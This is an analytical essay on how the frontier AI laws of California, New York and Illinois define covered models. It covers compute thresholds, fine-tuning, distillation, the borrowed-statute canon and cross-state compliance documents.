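Both readings of the law have drawbacks. Curl worries that counting the original training run would cover companies such as Airbnb, whose business isn't advancing AI. Leaving it out could let companies such as Cursor offer models near the frontier with little oversight. He suggests counting the total but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude companies such as Airbnb but add another vague phrase to the law. It would also need the Legislature's approval. Curl writes that California's Department of Technology can update the definition, but the department can only recommend changes.

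SB 53's drafters could have set a separate numerical threshold for fine-tuning, as SB 1047 did, or used a share of the original model's compute, as the European Commission does. Either rule would exclude light fine-tuning without a dispute about who used which compute, but companies could still lack the information to apply it. Alibaba, for instance, did not disclose the compute used to train Qwen, so a company that builds on it cannot confidently calculate a share or a total.

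Out of Control raises the related concern that the original developer might have to report changes made by strangers, because the act requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. It proposes one clarifying sentence. The risk seems small, because the duty applies before or when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and the natural reading is that the developer reports on its own deployments. The added sentence would still have been an easy precaution, particularly for developers that publish their weights.

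### Distilled models

A developer can use a large "teacher" model to train a much smaller "student". Take a student with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24

The student is about 37 times below the state threshold and would also be below the EU's 10^25. An early example in Epoch AI's essay is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta used the same approach for its smaller Llama 4 models, with a larger model called Behemoth as teacher. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that, for models of up to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning typically performs worse than distillation and costs substantially more.

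The reporting threshold in Biden's order was based on training compute, so it could miss a small "student" model distilled from a larger one. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model did not have this gap, because a student with 30 billion parameters and dangerous abilities could meet every condition. The state laws copied the compute threshold but not the test of abilities. The text New York's legislature first passed filled the gap with a clause on distillation, but the state lost that clause when it adopted California's definitions.

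Curl suggests that California may need to include the teacher's compute when it classifies the student. There are two ways to do this, and they give very different answers. Suppose the teacher has 400 billion parameters and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. To process the student's 15 trillion tokens, it performs about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

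Adding only this work brings the student's total to about 1.5 × 10^25, still far below 10^26. If the teacher's own training is counted, the total exceeds 2 × 10^26, and every student of that teacher would be a frontier model, even one too small to do anything dangerous. New York's deleted clause avoided this result by requiring the student to have similar or equivalent capabilities and to cost more than $5 million.

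The existing text may already cover some students. If a developer makes a student by removing parts of the teacher and retraining the rest, the developer has arguably materially modified "a preceding foundation model", so the teacher's original training run counts. If the student starts from random parameters, it is a new model, and only its own training clearly counts. The legal result would depend on an engineering choice that may have little effect on what the student can do.

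### "Broad data set" and "generality of output"

A company can compare its compute use with a numerical threshold, but none of the state definitions explains how varied a data set must be to be "broad", or how many kinds of output amount to "generality". In the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, Bogen calls these terms, and "wide range of distinctive tasks", under-defined and expects disputes over them. California took all three terms from Parliament's definition, which did not explain them either.

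California copied one defect that the EU's negotiators had already removed. In 2024 they dropped the phrase "designed for generality of output", which made the definition depend on what the developer intended. California enacted the phrase in 2025, and New York and Illinois copied it in 2026. A company with a highly capable model can therefore argue in all three states that the definition doesn't cover the model because it was designed for a single purpose.

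Coding models may provide the first serious test. A company that trained one with more than 10^26 operations could point out that its data was mostly code and that it sold the model only inside a programming tool. The state could answer that code can perform almost any task on a computer, and that a coding assistant must also understand instructions, explain its work and write documentation. The state has the better argument, particularly if the company started from a general model, but the words "designed for" give the company some basis for its position.

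The vague terms also affect what counts as a catastrophic risk. California and Illinois both exclude information that is already publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer whose chatbot repeats a dangerous laboratory method can use this exclusion if the method is in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a small open chatbot. If the only other source is a specialised biology model, the answer depends on whether that model's data was "broad". A frontier developer would usually want a narrow reading of "foundation model" only to keep its own model out of the law, but here a narrow reading would also help it by letting more sources count towards the exclusion.

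Parliament's odd use of "distinctive" instead of "distinct" is probably the least important defect. Regulators have no obvious reason to insist on the literal meaning of "distinctive", and a model that can write, translate and program would satisfy either wording.

### Specialised biological models

Biden's order had a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Consider a model with 10 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion letters of DNA, with each letter treated as a token:

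6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23

The order would have required a report on this model, but the model is more than 800 times too small to meet the general threshold in the state laws. Even if that threshold were lowered to 10^23, the laws might not cover the model, because its data is probably not "broad" and it was not designed for general output.

The laws are meant partly to reduce the risk of biological weapons, but their definitions omit specialised models, which might help someone make one. Bogen also lists narrow models with foreseeable harms among the models that California's definition misses.

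The exclusion is defensible. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Newsom questioned such thresholds in his veto of SB 1047, calls them the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. A high threshold spares developers such as a university laboratory with a DNA model. A separate rule for biological models could still exempt routine research, for example by applying only to models that can design or modify dangerous pathogens. None of the three states' frontier laws includes such a rule.

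### How the figure of 10^26 has aged

A July 2026 law firm alert, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, put the number of models above the threshold at "only a handful" and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm did not list the models, and an increase from a handful to 30 within months would be steep. Either its count was low or the projection was high, and developers publish too little for an outsider to tell which.

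Some of the best-known models of recent years appear to fall below the threshold.

| Model | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Developer's report |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |

These figures come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). All three models are above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, the model that OpenAI released as its flagship in August 2025 was not a frontier model under the law that Newsom signed the next month. It would qualify only if the true figure were at least about one and a half times the estimate. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, another model above that law's threshold, but the law would not require it to publish a transparency report for GPT-5.

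The 10^26 threshold is therefore becoming a less accurate test of which models are at the frontier, for two reasons. As computing becomes cheaper, more models will pass the threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier. At the same time, distillation and better training methods allow developers to build capable models below it. Raising the threshold would cover fewer of the models that are no longer near the frontier but would also exclude more capable ones, and lowering it would have the opposite effect.

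Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that compute costs money, so developers have a reason to use less of it even when no law exists. This objection is stronger than the usual complaint that companies will train just under the limit to avoid regulation, because a company's models can move below the threshold even if it is not trying to evade the law.

Critics of training compute as a measure still see a use for it. Ansari accepts it as a first screen for models that might be highly capable, and Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where companies spend the most on computation. Both want regulators to combine compute with other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look.

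The three states use a numerical threshold to decide which models their laws cover. Unlike the European Commission, their officials cannot extend the law to a dangerous model below the threshold, so covering one would require new legislation. Leaving out a dangerous model is a more serious error than including a harmless one, because most of the duties concern disclosure and place relatively little burden on the developer.

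Defenders of a numerical threshold can reply that legislators can change a number more easily than a loose description of abilities. California's yearly review gives them a regular occasion to do so, and it may well lead to a new figure rather than a new kind of test. Illinois has only a general report. Edly-Allen's 11 May draft would have required the first one from January 2028, but the enacted text gives the agency until January 2029.

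## Whether shared wording makes the laws work together

Governor Hochul and the technology groups that welcomed her amendments expected companies to benefit from a common text. How much they benefit depends on legal interoperability, the degree to which complying with, applying or interpreting one law also serves for another. Interoperability depends on whether the laws cover the same models, whether courts and agencies will interpret the words the same way, whether one set of documents can satisfy several governments, and whether the texts will stay the same. Two laws can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

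### Coverage in the three states and the EU

The California, New York and Illinois laws cover nearly the same models. In its alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the threshold definitions "materially identical" and expects almost any developer that California or New York covers to fall under the Illinois act too. That expectation is right for a large company that offers a chatbot nationwide.

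The remaining differences are mostly outside the definitions. California's act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, according to the copy in AGORA. New York and Illinois have no such clause. All three states let a developer redact published documents to protect national security, but this does not cover incident reports. A developer whose defence contract forbade it to disclose an incident would therefore have a statutory excuse for not reporting it in California, but not in New York or Illinois.

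California also defines "catastrophic risk" twice. The definition in its main chapter covers only risks from frontier models, while the one in its whistleblower chapter covers risks from foundation models of any size. Suppose a safety employee at a frontier developer warns the Attorney General that one of the company's small models could help someone make a biological weapon. California protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. Illinois adapted the whistleblower rules but has only the frontier-model definition, so it would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the company had also broken the Illinois act. New York's act has no whistleblower rules.

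The EU's rules overlap much less closely with the states' laws. A model above the states' threshold has used more than ten times the computation at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the EU's upper tier includes most of the models that the states cover and many others. The table assumes that each company offers its model in the EU and all three states.

| Model | Developer's revenue | Three states | EU upper tier |
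|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 5 × 10^25 operations | $2 billion | Not a frontier model | Presumed to be in it |
| General model, 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Basic duties only | Presumed to be in it, with no revenue test |
| General model, 2 × 10^26, far behind the leaders | $2 billion | All duties | Presumed to be in it, but the provider can contest this |
| Small general model with exceptional abilities, 8 × 10^24 | $2 billion | Not a frontier model | The Commission can designate it |
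| Coding model with wide abilities, 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | All duties, unless it was not "designed for" generality | Presumed to be in it |

A company's classification under California's law is a good guide to its classification in New York and Illinois, but not in the EU. The mismatch with the EU comes mostly from the numerical thresholds, the revenue test and the Commission's power to decide individual cases. The phrases borrowed from European law make little difference.

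### How American courts treat borrowed statutes

When a legislature copies wording that courts have already interpreted, American judges presume that it meant to adopt the interpretation too. This rule is often called the borrowed-statute canon.

A leading example is the Supreme Court of California's *Los Angeles Met. Transit Authority v. Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen* (1960). A public authority that had taken over two private transit companies asked the courts to declare that its unionised workers could not strike. Public employees generally had no right to strike unless a statute gave them one. The statute that created the authority let its employees "engage in other concerted activities" for collective bargaining or mutual protection. Sixteen words of this clause also appeared in several federal labour laws, and courts had consistently held that those words covered peaceful strikes.

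Although the earlier cases concerned private employees, the court presumed that the legislature had wanted that meaning and ruled for the union. It found support in other parts of the act, such as a promise that workers would lose no benefits in the takeover. Justice Schauer dissented, arguing that the US Supreme Court had read the same words the opposite way when the government was the employer. The judges therefore disagreed about which interpretation the legislature had borrowed, even with a long record of rulings on identical words.

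Small edits do not defeat the presumption, but larger ones can. In *Belridge Farms v. Agricultural Labor Relations Bd* (1978), the California court applied federal rulings to a state labour law whose drafters had added a 30-day filing deadline to the federal text. In the Oregon case *State v. Meyer*, the court rejected a defendant's argument that Oregon had adopted New York's interpretation of a law on contraband, noting that Oregon's drafters had made a "substantial alteration" to the New York text.

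By this standard, Illinois made a small edit when it added the word "researching" to California's definition of "deploy". The state's shortened definition of "frontier developer" is closer to the Oregon case, because the drafters removed the words that indicate whose computation counts.

New York has the same rule, which the court in *Zaloom v. Ganim* applied to a commercial statute by looking to a Massachusetts decision on identical wording. Illinois courts have also accepted the rule, except for interpretations that conflict with the state's own policy.

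#### Why the rule helps little here

The presumption applies to rulings that existed when the borrowing state passed its law. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York adopted its definitions in March, and Illinois followed in July. No court appears to have interpreted the definitions by then, so New York and Illinois copied words that had no settled meaning. Later Californian rulings may persuade judges in the other two states, but the presumption gives those judges no reason to conclude that their legislators meant to adopt those rulings.

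The older sources are even less useful. Parliament's definition was never enacted, so no court could apply it, and Biden's order was in force for less than 15 months. The AI Act is in force, but its negotiators replaced the phrases that California copied. A Court of Justice ruling on the meaning of "significant generality" would therefore not interpret California's phrase, "designed for generality of output".

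Laws that share a threshold may still count operations differently. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in Biden's order, which is 10^26 operations. But the states left out the order's rule that storing a value counts as an operation. No court has ruled on the omission, so a judge could treat it as a deliberate rejection of the rule or as a sign that the drafters thought the meaning obvious. If counting stored values added 5% to the total, a model that used 9.6 × 10^25 operations without them would pass the threshold.

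When a law is copied from one jurisdiction to another and then to a third, the third can also inherit conflicting interpretations, a problem the U.S. Supreme Court faced in *Coulam v. Doull* (1890). John Coulam's will left everything to his wife. Utah's statute gave a share to children whom a will did not mention, unless the omission was intentional, and the Court had to decide whether evidence from outside the will could prove his intention. Utah had based its statute on California's, which was adapted from a Massachusetts law. Massachusetts courts allowed such evidence, but California's highest court had refused it before Utah adopted the text, because California's version lacked a few words of the original.

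The Supreme Court sided with Massachusetts. It acknowledged the usual rule but thought California's distinction unsound and preferred the interpretation from the original source. An Illinois judge who disagreed with a Californian ruling could likewise turn to the sources of California's text. Here, however, those sources are an unenacted definition and a research paper, neither of which comes with court decisions.

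The research paper may still matter, because the 1960 decision mentions another Californian rule, under which technical words that have acquired a particular meaning in law keep that meaning. Engineers' understanding can similarly help a judge interpret terms such as "fine-tuning" and "reinforcement learning", which the three acts use without defining. It helps less with "broad", which has no agreed technical minimum.

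#### What could bring readings together or apart

A legislature can instruct courts to interpret a law consistently with other states' versions. New York's partnership law, printed in *2016 New York Laws* (2016), tells courts to interpret it so as "to make uniform the law of those states which enact it". None of the three frontier acts has a similar sentence, although Hochul promoted New York's act as a common benchmark. California's act tells judges to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. New York and Illinois did not copy that instruction, so California judges have a reason to read "broad data set" generously that judges in the other two states lack.

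Shared methods of interpretation may partly compensate. *State-Federal Borrowing in Statutory Interpretation*, a law review article, finds that state courts are free to reject federal principles of interpretation but almost never do. Judges in the three states will therefore probably use similar methods, but they can still reach different results, as the majority and the dissent did in the 1960 case.

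Rulings will probably be rare, because only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties in each state, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. An early ruling could come from a whistleblower's lawsuit in California, where employees can sue under the act's whistleblower chapter. The judge might have to decide whether the employer was a "frontier developer" or whether its product was a "foundation model".

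Agencies may act sooner than courts. If New York's financial regulator published a rule on what counts as a broad data set, companies might follow it nationwide, but the rule would not bind officials in California or Illinois.

New York and Illinois also both fine a person who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, but neither act defines that term. The drafters presumably meant a frontier model of a large frontier developer. Illinois copied the error, along with the registration rules, from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). California's law does not have this problem.

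### The debate on legal transplants

Comparative lawyers have argued for decades about whether a rule stays the same after a country borrows it. According to Graziadei's history of the subject, Alan Watson's book *Legal Transplants* made borrowing a central topic in 1974, and Pierre Legrand's essays later started a controversy.

Watson held that legal systems borrow from one another all the time. He thought they take rules, concepts and institutions, which people can write down and use elsewhere, but not the spirit of the legal system these came from. He accepted that a rule changes when it moves to another legal system, but thought that sharing a statutory rule could lead lawyers in different countries to think more alike.

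Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’*, argues that a rule cannot be transplanted from one legal system to another at all. In his view, a rule consists of both its words and the meaning that a local legal culture gives them, and only the words can be copied.

In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) argues that a foreign rule irritates its new surroundings rather than settling into them like a transplanted organ. It sets off a series of unexpected changes, so an attempt to unify the law can produce new differences. His example is a European consumer directive that brought the continental principle of good faith into British contract law, where it caused a great deal of trouble.

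Legrand's objection is strongest for the wording's move from Parliament's draft to California's SB 53. In Parliament's draft, the three conditions had to separate the models with legal duties from all the others. In SB 53, the compute threshold mostly determines which models have duties, and the conditions will seldom decide whether a model is covered. The same words therefore have a different function, and a European official's experience with them would be of limited use in California. The objection is weaker between the American states, whose lawyers share much of their training and methods. Watson's prediction fits these states better, and law firms already analyse the three acts in a single table.

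Teubner's idea of irritation helps to explain the rules that New York and Illinois added around the definitions. New York took California's text but assigned it to its financial regulator, and it required large frontier developers to register, name their major owners and pay a share of the costs of the office that oversees them. Illinois then copied the registration rules and assigned them to its emergency management agency. Nothing in California's definitions called for registration. Still, ordinary bargaining between Hochul and the legislature explains these rules at least as well as irritation does.

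### One set of documents for several laws

A developer can use much of the same paperwork in all three states. Each requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to cover the same ten subjects, and each accepts a transparency report included in a longer document, such as the system card that companies commonly publish with a new model.

| Requirement | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
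| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | As in California, from 2028 |
| Risk summaries in the transparency report | Any format | Any format | Machine-readable |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
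| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The simplest approach is to meet the strictest version of each requirement everywhere. A company would write one framework with the detail New York requires, publish its risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and report every incident to all four offices within 72 hours. Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit. The firm advises developers to compare their California and New York governance structures with the Illinois requirements and fill the gaps.

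Shared definitions only partly explain why the laws work together. According to the findings of California's act, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The states based their duties on this kind of document, which companies had been producing for worldwide use. New York's original act used its own definition of a frontier model but also required a safety protocol, and a developer could probably have adapted its existing framework to meet that requirement.

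A company that uses one document in several states still has separate legal duties in each. Each act describes its duties as cumulative with those under other laws, so complying with New York's act does not automatically satisfy Illinois's. A company that breaks a promise in its framework could face a penalty in each state. From 2028, the combined maximum for a first violation would be $3 million. For a repeated violation it would be $7 million, because New York and Illinois raise their limits to $3 million each while California's stays at $1 million.

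The Illinois audit could also affect enforcement elsewhere. The auditor must describe any material departure from the act's requirements, including the developer's duty to comply with its framework, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. If the developer uses the same framework in all three states, the attorneys general of California and New York could use the published findings as evidence.

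#### Accepting federal standards

All three acts have a procedure that lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead. In California it works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document by regulation. The document's standards for reporting incidents must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
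2. A developer declares that it will follow the designated document.
3. California treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it violates the Californian act.

The last step can make voluntary guidance binding. If a federal agency issues a guidance document it has no power to enforce, California could still penalise a large frontier developer that declared it would follow the document and then did not. The office must withdraw the designation if the document no longer meets the conditions.

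New York's version also covers only incident reports, and the developer must send the state copies of what it sends to federal authorities. Illinois went further. Under a section of its act titled "Interoperability", the state's emergency management agency "shall" designate suitable federal documents, where the other two states use "may". A developer that follows a designated document can satisfy the whole act, but the document must also require independent audits comparable to those in Illinois.

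The audit condition may leave the agency with nothing to designate. Latham & Watkins points to President Trump's 2026 order, which set up a voluntary review of new models. That review alone would not meet the condition, but the firm suggests that a later federal framework with audits, incident reports and risk assessments could qualify.

None of these procedures depends on identical definitions. California could accept a federal reporting standard with a different threshold if the reporting requirements were equivalent. Compliance with another state's law does not satisfy any of the three acts, even though the states' definitions match. For example, a developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours must still report it to California.

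#### The unenacted Illinois alternative

Illinois's SB 3444, the liability bill that OpenAI endorsed for a time, would have let developers rely on a wider range of outside rules and agreements. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would have met the bill's conditions if it agreed "to be bound by" the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act. That article provides for codes of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The developer could instead have made an agreement letting a federal agency test its models. A separate clause would have accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework.

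The European route was a weak condition for protection from liability for mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage, because a developer only had to agree to the European requirements, whether or not it met them. The bill required developers using the federal route to certify their agreement to the Attorney General, but not those using the European route.

The bill used none of Parliament's wording but would have recognised European requirements, whereas SB 53 uses Parliament's three conditions almost verbatim and does not recognise European compliance. Legislators can make the same safety work count in several places by writing a recognition clause, whatever definitions the laws use.

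### If California raises its threshold

Suppose that in 2027 California's Legislature raises the threshold to 10^27 operations, effective January 2028, while New York and Illinois keep theirs at 10^26. Company A has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Company B has trained a similar model and a larger one with 2 × 10^27. Both companies have more than $500 million in revenue, operate nationwide and have no larger training runs under way.

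Company A is no longer a frontier developer in California. It stops sending the state incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, and no longer risks a penalty there. But it saves little, because it must keep its framework, transparency reports and incident procedures for the other two states, and Illinois still requires an audit. Company B remains a frontier developer everywhere, but California's duties now apply only to the larger model.

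California would lose more than Company A would gain. State officials would no longer receive the company's reports directly. The company's safety staff would also lose the protection of the special whistleblower chapter, because that chapter takes its definition of "frontier developer" from the main act, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply. The yearly review does not cover this side effect, so legislators could easily overlook it.

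Lowering a threshold would matter much more. If New York lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^25, national developers would have to produce transparency reports for many models that California and Illinois did not cover. The strictest state largely determines how much compliance work a company operating in every state must do, so if one state loosened its law, companies would not have much less to do unless the others followed.

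Repairing the wording could make the laws diverge in a different way. If California also amended its definition of "frontier developer" to exclude companies that lightly fine-tune someone else's model, a New York retailer that does this could argue that California had merely clarified what the shared words always meant. New York's Attorney General could answer that California had changed the law, and that New York's older text must therefore cover the retailer. The borrowed-statute canon would not settle the dispute, because it concerns earlier court rulings, not later amendments.

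If the three texts diverge, no procedure would automatically realign them. California's review considers federal and international thresholds, but its list of criteria does not mention other states. Legislators in New York and Illinois would have to notice California's change and decide to follow it. Those legislators could have tied their definitions to California's code as amended from time to time, which would have kept the texts aligned. But that would have let California's Legislature decide whom New York and Illinois regulate, and it might have raised constitutional objections.

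Two of the states at least prevented further divergence within their borders. California's act overrides any rule that a city or county adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois allows only the state to regulate frontier models, so Chicago cannot write its own definition. New York's act has no equivalent clause.

### A common template or one more standard

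Davis Wright Tremaine views these laws favourably, saying that the three states have established a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers will operate their models in those states and across the country. Supporters of this view can point to the nearly identical definitions and the reusable documents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

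Before Hochul signed New York's act, MultiState (2025) suggested that coordination between California and New York could also strengthen their laws against federal preemption. This argument is more political than legal, since Congress can override state laws just as easily when they match. Consistency between the laws might help more in a constitutional challenge based on interstate commerce, where a company could otherwise argue that states had imposed conflicting demands.

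The opposing view is that each new act adds another regulator, even when its definitions are familiar. The Future of Privacy Forum described concerns about a patchwork of requirements while California and New York were still working on different texts. It found that Hochul's amendments made the two states' texts more alike but left differences in reporting deadlines, disclosure, rulemaking and penalties. Illinois has since added an audit requirement, a second registration and two more offices that must receive incident reports.

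The favourable view is more convincing at present, at least for large developers. They can classify their models once for all three states, and most of the extra requirements do not conflict because they are stricter versions of the same task. A smaller frontier developer does not have to write a framework or commission an audit, but it must still report incidents to three states. The common standard will last only if the three legislatures continue to agree. California's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois acts take effect.
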